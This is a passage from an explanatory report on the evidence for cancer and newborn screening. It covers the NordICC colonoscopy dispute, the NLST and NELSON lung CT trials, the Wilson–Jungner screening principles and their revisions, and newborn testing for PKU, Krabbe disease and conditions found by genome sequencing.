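For men, this means about 125 invitations per death prevented, far fewer than for PSA screening. Women had a much smaller benefit, and the trial didn't show a clear reduction in their deaths. One reason may be that more of their tumours grow in the upper bowel, which the instrument can't reach.

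Most polyps would never become cancer, so doctors remove many of them needlessly. But removal usually takes minutes and needs no second appointment. Serious harm was also rare in the NordICC colonoscopy trial. *Effect of Colonoscopy Screening on Risks of Colorectal Cancer and Related Death* (2022) reports 15 major bleeds among 11,843 people examined, or about 1 in 800, and no perforations or screening-related deaths within 30 days. With so few examinations, the true perforation rate could still be as high as about 1 in 4,000. After 13 years, the invited group had about 96 fewer cancers than expected from the control group's rate, or roughly six cancers prevented per major bleed.

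### The dispute over colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is the most accurate bowel test, yet the evidence that it prevents deaths is weaker than for the stool test or sigmoidoscopy. In NordICC, the trial described in the first section, one invitation to colonoscopy cut the 13-year risk of bowel cancer from 1.80% to 1.46%, although only 42% of invited people attended. The risk of dying from bowel cancer in the invited group was 0.88 times that in the uninvited group, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.08, so screening may have prevented anywhere from none to almost a third of these deaths.

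Supporters stress the low attendance. After the ten-year results, David Lieberman of the American Gastroenterological Association told Healio (2022) that colonoscopy works "if it is completed", and cited a 50% reduction in deaths among people who had the examination. The American Cancer Society saw no reason to change its advice, according to Euronews (2022). Kaminski and colleagues now put the reduction in deaths among people who attend at 30%, with an interval from 74% lower to 25% higher. They used a different statistical method this time, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the new estimate is too uncertain to support a confident claim.

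Hermann Brenner and his colleagues argue in *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists* that NordICC underestimates the benefit. The trial's investigators meant to exclude anyone who had already had bowel cancer, but they removed 0.29% of the control group on these grounds and only 0.20% of the invited group. More people with an earlier cancer may therefore have remained in the invited group. Brenner and his colleagues also suspect that cancer registries were about two years behind, which would leave out more cases from the control group because its cancers appeared later. Correcting for such a delay would raise the ten-year difference between the groups from 0.22 to 0.44 percentage points.

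The newer results let us check the second argument. The two groups began to diverge after about six years. If the gap had kept widening steadily, it would have reached about 0.39 points at 13 years without a delay in registration, or about 0.55 points with a two-year delay. The actual gap was 0.34 points. The margin of error is wide, but there is no sign of a large hidden benefit.

Brenner's group also objects that many people in the control group probably had colonoscopies outside the trial. Surveys suggest that 20–40% of people of this age in the countries concerned had had one within ten years. According to AGA, the investigators reply that registry data from Norway and Poland show negligible screening outside the trial. Both claims can be true, because doctors also use colonoscopy to investigate symptoms. They can remove polyps during those examinations too, which may have reduced the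 difference between the groups even if nobody in the control group had screening.

Better treatment has probably reduced the number of deaths that screening can prevent. When the investigators planned the NordICC trial, they expected 0.82% of the control group to die of bowel cancer, but only 0.47% did. If colonoscopy halved the risk of death for the 42% who attended, the invited group would have 21% fewer deaths. At the observed death rate, the trial would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting that reduction. NordICC's failure to show fewer deaths is therefore weak evidence against colonoscopy.

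The investigators are pessimistic about screening's effect on deaths, but think that preventing cancer might be enough to justify it (Oslo University Hospital's *European trial led by Michael Bretthauer fast-tracked in the The Lancet*). This seems reasonable, because a person who never gets bowel cancer avoids surgery and perhaps chemotherapy. But many people had a colonoscopy because they were told it would reduce their risk of dying from the disease. Aasma Shaukat, a gastroenterologist who wrote a commentary on the trial, asks how many procedures it takes to prevent one death. If the observed difference in deaths is real, it takes about 700 procedures over 13 years.

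The trial also shows that a very accurate test does less good when people dislike it. About 250 of the 375 cancers in the invited group occurred in people who never had the examination. A less sensitive stool test may prevent more deaths in a population if many more people will take it, especially since they can repeat it at home every year or two.

### Lung screening

Lung cancer has no precursor that doctors can easily remove, so screening uses low-dose CT scans to look for small tumours in people who have smoked heavily for decades. The two largest trials were the American National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) and NELSON, in the Netherlands and Belgium.

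| | NLST | NELSON |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53,454 men and women | 13,195 men in the main analysis |
| Comparison | Three annual CT scans or chest X-rays | Four CT scans over 5.5 years or no screening |
| Positive scans | 24% | 2% |
| Positive scans that were correct | 4% | 44% |
| Lung cancer deaths with CT | 20% lower (7% to 27%) | 24% lower (6% to 39%) |
| Deaths from any cause with CT | 7% lower (1% to 14%) | 1% higher (8% lower to 11% higher) |

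In its first round, NLST's scan had a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of only 73%. Most of the false positives were scars or other harmless nodules (small spots on the lung). Screening still prevented one lung cancer death for every 320 people screened, because doctors could usually follow up a nodule with another scan. Some patients had more dangerous, invasive procedures. In the CT group, 16 people died within 60 days of one, and six of them did not have lung cancer. The procedures may not have caused all these deaths, but the comparison of total deaths includes them either way.

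NLST is unusual in finding fewer deaths from any cause, 1,877 compared with 2,000. But lung cancer accounted for only 87 of the 123 fewer deaths. Screening is unlikely to have prevented most of the other 36, so part of the difference was probably chance. After 12 years the total death rate was 3% lower, a difference chance could explain. The evidence that screening reduced lung cancer deaths is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced total deaths.

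Overdiagnosis from CT lung screening seems modest. After about 11 years, the CT group had 1,701 lung cancers and the X-ray group 1,681. An earlier analysis had classified about 18% of the cancers found by CT as overdiagnosed, but most of the CT group's excess of cancers disappeared as more were diagnosed in the X-ray group. If chest X-rays also find some harmless tumours, this comparison slightly understates overdiagnosis.

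### Why lung screening is restricted to heavy smokers

NLST admitted people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years and still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. Even within this group, the benefit of screening depended heavily on risk. In 2013, Kovalchik and colleagues divided the participants into five equal groups by their predicted risk of dying of lung cancer.

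| | Lowest-risk fifth | Highest-risk fifth |
|---|---|---|
| People screened per lung cancer death prevented | 5,276 | 161 |
| People with false positives per death prevented | 1,648 | 65 |

False alarms were about equally common per person in each group, or slightly more common in the high-risk group, but the high-risk group had far more deaths to prevent. The balance would usually be worse still among people who have never smoked, and screening them could easily do net harm. Very high risk can also limit the benefit of screening, because some heavy smokers are too ill for lung surgery or will soon die of heart disease.

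### Watching small nodules instead of cutting

NLST counted any nodule at least 4 mm across as positive and left the follow-up to local doctors. NELSON used software to measure nodule volume and set the follow-up for each size range in advance. Participants whose nodules were under 50 cubic millimetres waited for the next routine scan. Those with nodules between 50 and 500 cubic millimetres had another scan about three months later and saw a lung specialist only if the nodule was growing fast. Those with larger nodules saw a specialist without waiting for a second scan.

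The repeat scan shows whether a nodule has grown, which a single image can't. Scars stay the same size, while dangerous tumours usually grow. Waiting three months carries some risk, but much less than operating on every nodule of uncertain size.

NELSON's share of positive scans was low partly because it classed medium-sized nodules as "indeterminate", and 9% of the men needed at least one extra scan. For a healthy person, though, an extra scan is much better than a biopsy or an operation. NELSON found a relative reduction in lung cancer deaths at least as large as NLST's, so the restrained follow-up doesn't seem to have led to many extra deaths.

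American radiologists later raised the usual minimum size for a positive first scan to 6 mm. In NLST's first round, the new rules would have cut the share of cancer-free people with a false positive from 27% to 13%, but sensitivity would have fallen from 94% to 85%. The next annual scan may find some of the missed cancers, though a fast-growing tumour may spread before then.

### What the three programmes share

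Cervical and bowel screening look for a slow-growing precursor that doctors can remove easily. Lung screening has no such precursor to look for and instead relies on testing people at high risk. In all three, a positive result usually leads first to a mild response: a closer look at the cervix, a colonoscopy or another scan. Most programmes also repeat the test, and the better ones specify who needs further examination and when.

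These features don't all help in the same way. The large British ovarian trial repeated its tests every year and controlled the follow-up carefully, but it didn't reduce deaths. Repetition makes up for missed cases only if there is still time to treat them, and good follow-up rules reduce harm but don't make early treatment more effective. By contrast, a single sigmoidoscopy prevented deaths among Norwegian men, because removing a polyp stops a cancer from developing.

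Screening can also be worthwhile when the treatment is harsh. Surgeons treat early lung cancer by removing part of the lung, which is a major operation. Lung screening can still do more good than harm because untreated lung cancer is usually fatal, and because doctors operate on only a small fraction of the people whose scans show a nodule.

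## The Wilson–Jungner principles and their revisions

Cervical, bowel and lung screening all look for a disease that doctors can treat better if they find it early. WHO included this requirement in the ten screening principles it published in 1968, before nearly all the trials described so far had begun. Many committees still start from these principles when they decide whether to screen, so it matters whether the principles would have led them to approve the programmes that worked and reject the ones that didn't.

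### The ten principles of 1968

The list appeared in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968). Max Wilson was a principal medical officer at the British Ministry of Health, and Gunnar Jungner ran the clinical chemistry department at a Gothenburg hospital. WHO commissioned their report because screening was becoming more important in rich countries, where doctors were arguing over smear tests and regular check-ups for executives. Under a notice in the report, the two men alone were responsible for its views, so the list was expert advice and not an official WHO standard.

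Few of Wilson and Jungner's ideas were new. Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization’s Public Health Paper-34*, traces many of them to American publications of the previous 15 years. A 1951 conference had produced ten criteria, eight of which resemble the later principles. Schielen also argues that Wilson wrote almost the whole report.

| | Number in the report | Principle in plain words |
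|---|---|---|
| Condition | 1 | The disease is an important health problem |
| | 4 | It has an early stage that doctors can recognise |
| | 7 | Doctors understand its natural history well enough |
| Test | 5 | A suitable test exists |
| | 6 | People find the test acceptable |
| Treatment | 2 | Doctors have an accepted treatment |
| | 3 | Clinics can diagnose and treat the people who need it |
| | 8 | Doctors agree on whom to treat |
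| Programme | 9 | The cost is reasonable compared with other medical spending |
| | 10 | Screening continues over time instead of being a one-off campaign |

The report's explanations of the principles are more demanding than the list itself. Wilson and Jungner thought that an accepted treatment was perhaps the most important requirement. But when screening finds a disease earlier, there must also be evidence that earlier treatment improves the outcome, because otherwise the patient gains nothing from the diagnosis. Understanding a disease's natural history means knowing which changes are disease and which are normal variation, whether the early changes get worse, and whether treatment can stop or reverse them.

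Wilson and Jungner worried especially about people whose results fell near the cut-off. By one common definition at the time, about 13% of adults in England and Wales had diabetes, and nobody knew whether treating the milder cases helped. They wanted researchers to run randomised trials quickly, because once doctors routinely treat a condition, they consider it unethical to withhold the treatment from a control group.

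Wilson and Jungner's advice on test errors has held up less well. They would accept a fairly high rate of false positives but wanted very few missed cases. Their discussion of glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, shows the problem with this. In a Welsh survey of 4,246 people, an eye-pressure test helped to find seven new patients but raised roughly 365 false alarms. They concluded that eye clinics couldn't cope with so many referrals, and suggested concentrating on people over 40 who were related to a glaucoma patient. They also doubted the value of mass X-rays for lung cancer, and wanted doctors to use mammograms only for diagnosis until a trial had shown that screening helped. So the list did restrain screening when Wilson and Jungner applied it themselves.

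### The lists of 2008 and 2018

Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age*, reviewed more than 50 lists of screening criteria from the previous 40 years. Their article appeared in WHO's *Bulletin*, and Andermann worked at WHO, but it was a synthesis by four researchers and not a formal WHO revision. They drew together ten "emerging" criteria:

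1. The programme responds to a recognised need.
2. Its organisers define the objectives at the outset.
3. They define the target population.
4. Scientific evidence shows that the programme is effective.
5. The programme integrates education, testing, clinical services and management.
6. It has quality assurance and ways to minimise the risks of screening.
7. It ensures informed choice, confidentiality and respect for autonomy.
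8. It promotes equity and access for the whole target population.
9. The organisers plan its evaluation from the outset.
10. The overall benefits outweigh the harm.

Some of these ideas were in the 1968 report but not among its ten principles. Wilson and Jungner cited earlier proposals that health services should judge screening by whether it reduced illness and death, and they recommended free smear tests so that poorer women would attend. Informed choice, however, was new. Wilson and Jungner thought a family doctor needed to tell a patient his screening result only if he had a disease that needed treatment. Andermann and colleagues attribute the addition of informed choice to a general move away from paternalism in medicine.

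Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018), in *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, found 41 lists containing 367 different principles, which they merged into 12. They then asked screening experts to rate the importance and clarity of each in two rounds, and refined the wording after each round. Of the 56 experts they invited, 18 took part in the first round and 12 in the second.

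| | The 12 principles of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Condition | Frequency and severity; natural history; target population |
| Test and treatment | Accuracy and safety of the test; clear interpretation of results; agreed care after a positive result |
| Programme | Infrastructure; coordination with the health system; ethics and acceptability; benefits and harms; economic evaluation; quality and performance management |

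According to *Evaluating the Integration of Genomics into Cancer Screening Programmes*, eight of the 12 principles overlap with the 1968 list and four are new. Half of the 12 concern the programme, compared with three of the original ten by Dobrow and colleagues' count.

This process measured agreement among experts, not whether programmes that met the principles did better than others. The agreement was not fully independent either, because 31 of the lists cited Wilson and Jungner, and the organisers looked for experts partly among people who had written earlier lists. The principle on benefits and harms also has a loophole, because it accepts "ongoing studies" in place of good evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms. PSA screening could have met this principle in the 1990s, while the large trials were still running.

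### Scoring three programmes on what doctors knew at the time

The table scores three programmes against the 1968 principles, using roughly what doctors knew when each began. The scores are judgements. The table leaves out cost and continuity because they varied too much between countries.

| | Cervical smears (1960s) | Infant neuroblastoma (Japan, 1985) | PSA testing (1990s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important problem | Met | Met | Met |
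| Early stage | Met | Apparently met | Met |
| Natural history | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Suitable test | Apparently met | Apparently met | Doubtful |
| Acceptable test | Mostly met | Met | Met |
| Accepted treatment | Met | Met | Met |
| Facilities | Varied | Met | Met |
| Agreement on whom to treat | Met | Apparently met | Doubtful |

Japan's health ministry could have judged that screening infants for neuroblastoma met almost every Wilson–Jungner principle. The exception was the requirement to understand the disease's natural history, because nobody had shown that infants' small tumours grow into the metastatic cancers of older children. If the ministry had taken this principle seriously, it would have rejected the programme or begun with a controlled study like Quebec's.

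PSA testing failed on the same principle, because doctors couldn't tell which tumours were dangerous. They also had no randomised comparison of surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring for the cancers the test found. These gaps were a good warning of overtreatment, but they didn't rule out a benefit, and the European trial later found that screening prevented some deaths from prostate cancer.

Cervical screening is a difficult case for the seventh principle. In 1968 Wilson and Jungner considered the evidence for it relatively strong, but they admitted that nobody had fully established how often carcinoma in situ, an early lesion that has not yet invaded surrounding tissue, becomes invasive cancer. Estimates ran from a quarter to two thirds. They also knew of no fall in deaths directly attributable to treating these lesions. A committee that read the principle strictly would therefore have stopped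 a programme that went on to prevent many deaths.

Researchers had evidence from following patients that cervical lesions can become invasive, and they estimated that this takes 10 to 13 years on average. They had no comparable evidence for neuroblastoma. The principle that a disease's natural history should be understood is therefore the most useful of the ten for predicting when screening will fail, provided that a committee asks how good the evidence is instead of treating the question as a yes or no.

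The stricter 2008 criterion, which requires evidence of effectiveness, would have stopped neuroblastoma screening in 1985 and PSA screening in the 1990s, but it would also have delayed smear tests. Wilson and Jungner thought that a trial of cervical screening had already become unethical in most places, though perhaps not where medical services were scarce. A trial much like the one they had in mind took place in rural India and reported its results in 2009. Judging by Norway's decades without an organised programme, many women would have died if screening had waited for those results. Waiting for evidence on neuroblastoma screening, however, spared thousands of North American children needless treatment.

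Most of the other principles were too vague to stop any screening programme. Surgery counted as an accepted treatment for an infant's tumour even if the tumour would have disappeared without it. Doctors could agree on whom to treat, as another principle required, and still be wrong. The requirement for a suitable test could even mislead a committee that followed the advice to avoid missed cases. Such a committee would have rated the PSA test above the smear, because PSA misses a smaller share of cancers than the smear does of precancerous lesions.

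Three programmes are too few to validate a list, and hindsight makes it easy to pick out the principle that mattered.

### No thresholds, no weights

*Wilson and Jungner Revisited* (Schnabel-Besson, Mütze et al., 2024) collected criticisms of the principles from 38 publications, with a focus on newborn screening. A frequent complaint is that words like "important", "suitable" and "adequately" have no thresholds, so two countries can apply the same list and reach opposite decisions. For example, in pilot projects that test newborns' genes, the median project covers almost 500 gene-disease pairs, but the projects agree on only about 50.

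Wilson and Jungner offered their list as a guide to planning and used the word "principles" only for convenience, but a guide of this kind doesn't help a committee that has to decide. *A New Approach to Objectively Evaluate Inherited Metabolic Diseases* turns six of the principles into a scoring algorithm and leaves the other four to each country because they are not clinical and measurable. The scoring should make rankings more consistent, but it omits the policy on whom to treat, which largely determined how much harm PSA testing did.

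The list also has no weights, so unlike the net-benefit formula in the second section, it can't show whether a gentle treatment makes up for a poor test. The last of the 2008 criteria, that benefits should outweigh harms, is in effect the conclusion of the whole assessment, and a committee can reach it only by putting numbers on several of the other items.

There is also no rule for a programme that meets, say, seven of the ten principles. In such cases, the 1968 report suggests screening only people at high risk, as with glaucoma, or doing research first. Wilson and Jungner wanted to keep such research separate from routine screening and to tell participants that it was experimental. A routine programme has to decide whom to treat, which may be the question the research is meant to answer.

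This advice also partly answers the objection that nobody can know the natural history of a rare disease before screening starts. Schnabel-Besson and colleagues point out that doctors at first see mostly severe cases, and that screening then reveals milder ones that may need no treatment. The Quebec and German neuroblastoma studies show that researchers can learn this from a controlled study without committing a whole country to screening. For much rarer diseases, though, even a very large study may find too few cases.

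### Who applies the principles

The principles are not binding on anyone unless a government gives some institution the power to apply them. Many countries have since set up screening committees, which Sturdy, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Half a Century of Wilson & Jungner*, discuss on the basis of a workshop with experts from nine countries. The committees' powers differed widely in 2020:

| | Role |
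|---|---|
| Health Council of the Netherlands | Assesses applications for government licences to screen the population |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | Makes recommendations, and insurers must cover the tests it grades highly |
| UK National Screening Committee | Advises the health systems of the four UK countries |
| Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care | Issues recommendations to doctors |

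Even strong committees usually control only organised programmes. They can't stop a doctor from offering a test to a patient who has come about something else. PSA testing spread this way although few committees had endorsed it, and a better list of principles would not have prevented that.

Such testing also changes the decision a committee faces. Sturdy and colleagues note that an organised programme may do less harm than the disorganised testing it replaces, even if it would not have been justified where nobody was being tested. Critics of the British decision on PSA screening make much the same argument. The 1968 principles include no comparison between a programme and the testing that already happens without it.

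Committees also have to make value judgements that no list of criteria can settle, such as how to weigh a prevented death against several needless operations. The result may depend on who takes part, because doctors, insurers and patients' groups have different interests. Sturdy and colleagues found little research on whom the committees consult or how this affects their decisions.

Committees with more power would plausibly prevent more harmful screening, but nobody seems to have tested this systematically. Several of the workshop's participants worked for such committees, which may have inclined them to think the committees useful. The history of neuroblastoma screening suggests that timing matters at least as much as formal powers. New South Wales decided against screening while it was still planning a programme, whereas Japan stopped only after some 17 years of nationwide testing.

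## Newborn screening: testing for conditions without a proven treatment

Newborn screening began with a disease that had an accepted treatment, as Wilson and Jungner required, but health services have since added diseases that doctors could do much less to treat.

### Phenylketonuria

People with phenylketonuria (PKU) can't properly break down phenylalanine, an amino acid found in protein, so it builds up in the blood and damages the growing brain. *The First Treatment for PKU* recounts that until 1951 doctors had no treatment, and most people with PKU had severe learning disabilities and needed institutional care. A mother in Birmingham, England, then pressed doctors to devise a diet low in phenylalanine for her daughter Sheila. *Ethical Issues Surrounding Newborn Screening* (Howell, 2021) explains that the diet helped but had to start before parents could notice anything wrong.

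Robert Guthrie, an American microbiologist, made this possible with a test that uses a few drops of blood from the baby's heel, dried on filter paper. *A pragmatic approach to the diagnosis of inborn errors of metabolism* describes the test. The laboratory lays a disc of the blood-soaked paper on a gel containing bacteria and a chemical that stops them from growing. Phenylalanine counteracts the chemical, so a high level in the blood lets the bacteria grow in a ring around the disc.

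By late 1962, laboratories had tested more than 100,000 newborns. A leading journal still rejected Guthrie's paper and published another that predicted a very high rate of false positives, according to *Robert Guthrie and the Trials and Tribulations of Newborn Screening*. A doctor in Massachusetts replied that his state had tested 50,000 babies without an excessive number of false positives and had found eight with PKU.

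PKU fits the ten principles almost perfectly. The disease is devastating, the test is cheap, and the diet prevents most of the damage if it starts within weeks of birth. Nobody ran a randomised trial, but children who started the diet as newborns developed far better than older siblings who started it late or not at all, a larger effect than any cancer screening trial has found.

The weak point of PKU screening in the 1960s was doctors' limited knowledge of how infants with raised phenylalanine develop without treatment. Some infants with mildly raised levels would develop normally on ordinary food, but doctors often couldn't distinguish them from infants with PKU and put some of them on the low-phenylalanine diet. Everyone needs some phenylalanine to grow, so a diet that is too strict can stunt a healthy infant's growth and damage the brain, which the diet is meant to protect. Doctors reported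 malnourished infants and some deaths, but there is no reliable count of how many healthy children the diet harmed.

Currier (2022), in *Newborn Screening Is on a Collision Course with Public Health Ethics*, says this problem lessened because doctors learned to recognise the milder condition and laboratories began to measure the ratio of phenylalanine to a related amino acid, which made the test more specific. Some children are still treated unnecessarily. *Optimizing the Phenylalanine Cut-Off Value in a Newborn Screening Program* describes a boy with the mild condition who spent 16 months on a restricted diet before switching to normal food.

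### One blood spot, dozens of diseases

Guthrie's method needed a separate test for each disease. Tandem mass spectrometry, which laboratories began to adopt for newborns in the 1990s, measures dozens of substances in a blood sample in a single run of a few minutes. The machine sorts the molecules by mass, breaks them apart and sorts the fragments. A laboratory that has bought the machine to test for PKU can look for many other metabolic disorders at almost no extra cost per baby, although each positive result still needs follow-up testing.

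American states used this freedom very differently, so in 2001 the federal government asked the American College of Medical Genetics, a professional body, for a uniform list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advisory Committee on Heritable Disorders in Newborns and Children (ACHDNC)* (2025), the college's experts recommended in January 2005 that every newborn be tested for 29 core conditions. They added 25 secondary conditions, which laboratories would come across while following up the core ones. A federal advisory committee unanimously endorsed the list that year, and the health secretary adopted a slightly longer version in 2010.

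A condition could therefore get onto the secondary list because the machine detects it, even if finding it does not help the child. The list still includes benign hyperphenylalaninaemia, which doctors once mistook for PKU.

Stefan Timmermans and Mara Buchbinder observed the effects of newborn screening in a genetics clinic and interviewed parents and geneticists for *Patients-in-Waiting* (2010). The title is their term for people who live under medical surveillance without being clearly healthy or ill. After some positive results, the doctors did not know what the condition was or whether the baby would fall ill. Timmermans and Buchbinder told Medical Xpress (2010) that there were many more positive results than the known rates of the diseases would predict. The number of affected families is unknown but probably small.

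Michael Watson, who led the work on the 2005 list, and two colleagues objected to the article and asked how it had passed peer review. Freese (2011) thinks they misread an article about diagnostic uncertainty as an attack on newborn screening. Both sides could be right about their own subject, since a programme can rescue many children and still leave others with uncertain diagnoses.

### Krabbe disease in New York

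Krabbe disease destroys the insulation around nerve fibres. In the early infantile form, babies become irritable and stiff by about six months, and most die by age two. The only treatment is a transplant of blood-forming stem cells, usually from donated umbilical cord blood. According to *Pediatrician involvement in communicating positive newborn screening results for Krabbe disease*, a transplant before symptoms begin slows the disease but doesn't stop the damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord.

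In August 2006 New York became the first state to screen all newborns for Krabbe disease, after pressure from parents. The main evidence was a 2005 report on 11 newborns who received transplants before they had symptoms. These newborns did much better than infants treated later, but their movement and speech were delayed, and half had been followed for three years or less. The table shows what happened in the first eight years of screening.

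| | Infants |
|---|---|
| Screened | 1,968,568 |
| Very low activity of the enzyme that Krabbe patients lack | 620 |
| Also had a suspicious gene variant, so doctors referred them | 348 |
| At no risk or low risk after further tests | 295 |
| At moderate or high risk, but without symptoms | 46 |
| Early infantile Krabbe disease | 5 |

(Two of the 348 infants never had the further tests.)

Of the five infants with the disease, one died at about 18 months after the parents declined a transplant. The other four had transplants at 24 to 41 days old, and two of them died of complications before they were three months old. The two survivors have serious disabilities. One could not walk unaided at eight, and the other had severe developmental delays at five. *Newborn Screening for Lysosomal Disease* calls these results "discouraging reading".

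Judging by the untreated child, the transplants may have shortened two infants' lives by more than a year each and given the other two several extra years with disabilities. Five cases are too few to show whether these outcomes are typical, but they give little reason to think screening helped these children much.

The results also showed how little doctors had known about the disease. Before screening, they estimated that 1 in 100,000 babies had it and that nine-tenths of those would fall ill in infancy. At that rate, New York should have found about 18 infantile cases. It found five, along with 46 children who might develop a later form. When the results appeared in 2016, the oldest of these 46 were about nine, and none was known to have symptoms.

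Some of the 46 may still fall ill, so it is too early to call them all overdiagnosed. Meanwhile, the parents of those at high risk had to watch for a fatal disease that might never develop. The programme recommended that these children have a neurological examination every month for the first year and less often until the age of ten. Their early work-up could also include brain scans and a spinal tap.

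Only 1.4% of the referred infants who had further tests had early infantile Krabbe disease. A second test on the same blood spot can raise this percentage a lot by measuring psychosine, the toxic substance that builds up in the disease. Illinois screened 494,147 samples and got 288 positive results, of which eight led to a diagnosis. *Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease* estimates that the psychosine test would cut the positives to 20, raising the predictive value from 2.8% to 40%. But six of the eight children had probable late-onset disease, and if only the two infantile cases count, the predictive value with the psychosine test would be 10%.

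In 2009 the federal committee voted eight to seven against recommending screening for Krabbe disease, according to Ficicioglu (2021), in *The Editor's Choice for Issue 2, Volume 7*. The disease joined the federal list in 2024, but only in its infantile form and with a minimum psychosine level. That should spare many families an uncertain result, but it doesn't make the transplant safer or more effective. *Consensus guidelines for newborn screening, diagnosis and treatment of infantile Krabbe disease* suggests that outcomes may improve if treatment starts within 30 days of birth. Only one of the four New York transplants met that deadline, and that infant died, so the suggestion still needs testing on more children.

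### Is a diagnosis worth having without a treatment?

Supporters of wider testing argue that a diagnosis can be a benefit even if doctors can't cure the disease. They point out that parents of a child with a rare disease may spend years going from one specialist to another. The US health department's press release *Secretary Kennedy Adds Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy, Metachromatic Leukodystrophy to Newborn Screenings* notes that most children with either disease are diagnosed at four or five, after they have lost abilities. A newborn test would shorten that search for children who will fall ill, but for New York's 46 children without symptoms, screening began a search that would otherwise have started later or not at all.

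The next premise is that families can use the knowledge. Parents who know that their son has Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, can consider this before having another child, and can enrol him in a trial of an early treatment. The possibility of such trials is the strongest part of the case, because researchers can hardly test a treatment that must begin before symptoms unless someone finds children at that stage. But parents rarely need the answer in their son's first week of life to decide about having another child, and a trial may help future patients more than the child who takes part.

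In this argument, these gains are reasons to test the baby, although they may go to other people. Currier gives the example of X-linked adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that can destroy the brain in boys. Girls who carry the gene rarely have symptoms before adulthood and may never have any. Some supporters want to test girls anyway because a positive result can lead doctors to an affected brother, so girls bear a burden mostly for the benefit of boys. The Netherlands chose to screen only boys.

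Supporters can reply that a child also benefits from having well-prepared parents. This argument is persuasive for a disease that will disable the child at age three, but much less so for one that may begin at 40. In the second case, early testing takes away the child's chance to decide as an adult whether to know.

Finally, supporters point out that one more test on blood already taken costs very little, but most of the burden comes from the follow-up, as the Krabbe programme showed. American states also usually test without asking for parents' consent. Currier explains that this is justified only if the disease is serious, urgent and treatable, so that a delay would do irreparable harm. If there is no treatment, the state loses nothing by asking first. So even if every earlier step holds, the supporters' argument is a case for offering such a test, but not for requiring it.

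Pompe disease, a muscle disorder, has been on the federal screening list since the 2010s. Treatment exists for infants, but only about 28% of cases begin in infancy, and doctors don't agree on when to treat the rest. Currier says screening enrols these late-onset patients in an "unconsented clinical trial of case management".

In *Family Attitudes regarding Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease*, a survey of affected families, 165 of 170 respondents wanted every state to screen for the disease. Their view deserves weight because they know what the disease does to a child. But 138 of them had a relative whose diagnosis came after symptoms, and only 20 had learned of the disease through newborn screening. The survey therefore provides little evidence about families whose children test positive and stay well.

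### Sequencing the genome at birth

Genome sequencing greatly increases the number of diseases that one blood sample can reveal. With parents' consent, the GUARDIAN study in New York tests babies for hundreds of gene variants linked to childhood diseases. Sequencing identified 120 of the first 4,000 babies as having a condition on the study's list, according to SciTechDaily's *Genomic Advances Promise New Era for Early Disease Detection in Infants* (2024). Standard screening had found only ten of the 120. One child had a lifesaving bone marrow transplant for an immune disorder that the standard test had missed. However, most of the 120 had G6PD deficiency, which usually causes problems only after an infection or exposure to certain drugs or foods.

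GUARDIAN has now enrolled 30,000 newborns, and 72.3% of the families approached agreed to take part, according to GeneDx (2026), the company that does the sequencing. Eight infants with a dangerous heart-rhythm disorder have started preventive drugs, as have six parents and an older sibling. Sequencing and the older tests each missed some cases that the other found, so sequencing can't simply replace the older tests. The study also has no unscreened comparison group, so it can't show how many of the babies it flagged would ever have fallen ill.

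Another American study, BRIDGES-NBS, is due to start this month and will screen for 777 conditions. The formula for repeated false positives also applies here, with conditions in place of rounds. If each test had a specificity of 99.99% and the errors were independent, about 7.5% of healthy babies would have at least one false positive. Laboratories can lower that figure by reporting only variants that clearly cause disease, but they will then miss more cases.

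Currier adds that variants are harder to interpret in people of non-European ancestry because genetic databases include too few such people. GeneDx reports similar rates of positive results across ancestries, excluding G6PD deficiency. This is encouraging but doesn't show equal accuracy, since a group with more false alarms and more missed cases could have the same rate of positive results.

England's Generation Study plans to sequence the genomes of 100,000 newborns, with their parents' consent, to look for more than 200 treatable conditions. The routine blood-spot test covers about ten. In 2025, the government announced that it wanted to sequence every newborn within ten years, although the study was still recruiting and could not yet show whether sequencing does more good than harm.

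### How the American list grows now

In April 2025 the US health department closed the federal advisory committee on newborn screening, weeks before it was to discuss Duchenne muscular dystrophy and metachromatic leukodystrophy, a fatal disease of the nervous system. The department attributed the closure to a presidential order to shrink the government, according to MS NOW's *Kennedy axes HHS committee advising states on genetic screening for newborns*. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., later told Congress that the committee had failed to develop new recommendations in the past two years, although Krabbe disease was added to the list of recommended tests the year before.

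Under the old procedure, outside experts reviewed the evidence, and the committee then rated the benefits and harms and voted. It had sent both diseases for review but had not voted on either. In August 2025 a federal health agency asked for public comments instead, and in December Kennedy added both to the list, bringing it to 40 core conditions. HHS says a scientific review came first, but no independent committee voted on whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

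The decisions may still have been right. The gene therapy for metachromatic leukodystrophy works best before symptoms begin, so a newborn test has a clear purpose. The case for Duchenne screening is weaker, since HHS claims only that early treatment slows the disease. A committee would have been most useful for judging cases like Duchenne.

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics oversees a volunteer group that hopes to fill the gap left by the old committee. Its announcement, *The Newborn Screening Collaborative Seeks Input on Conditions for Potential Review* (2026), promised transparent reviews of the evidence and a first official meeting in the summer of 2026. The group can advise states, which still choose their own tests, but it doesn't have the committee's formal role.

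### When research may come before treatment

If researchers never test infants for diseases without a proven treatment, they may never find out whether early treatment would work. Such testing is easiest to justify when parents agree to it, the disease begins in childhood, and researchers can use the results to answer a question that matters for future patients. They should also decide in advance how to follow up positive results and what would make them stop the study.

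New York met some of these conditions. Its doctors planned the follow-up, tracked the children and published results that led several other states to hold back from screening. But the state tested nearly two million infants without asking their parents, and doctors used an unvalidated scoring system to decide which newborns should have a dangerous transplant.

If 72% of parents had agreed to take part, as in GUARDIAN, a voluntary study would have taken about 11 years instead of eight to find five cases. Missing more than a quarter of infants would be indefensible for PKU, because untreated children are harmed so badly, but in 2006 it was far from clear that infants with Krabbe disease would have lost anything by being missed.

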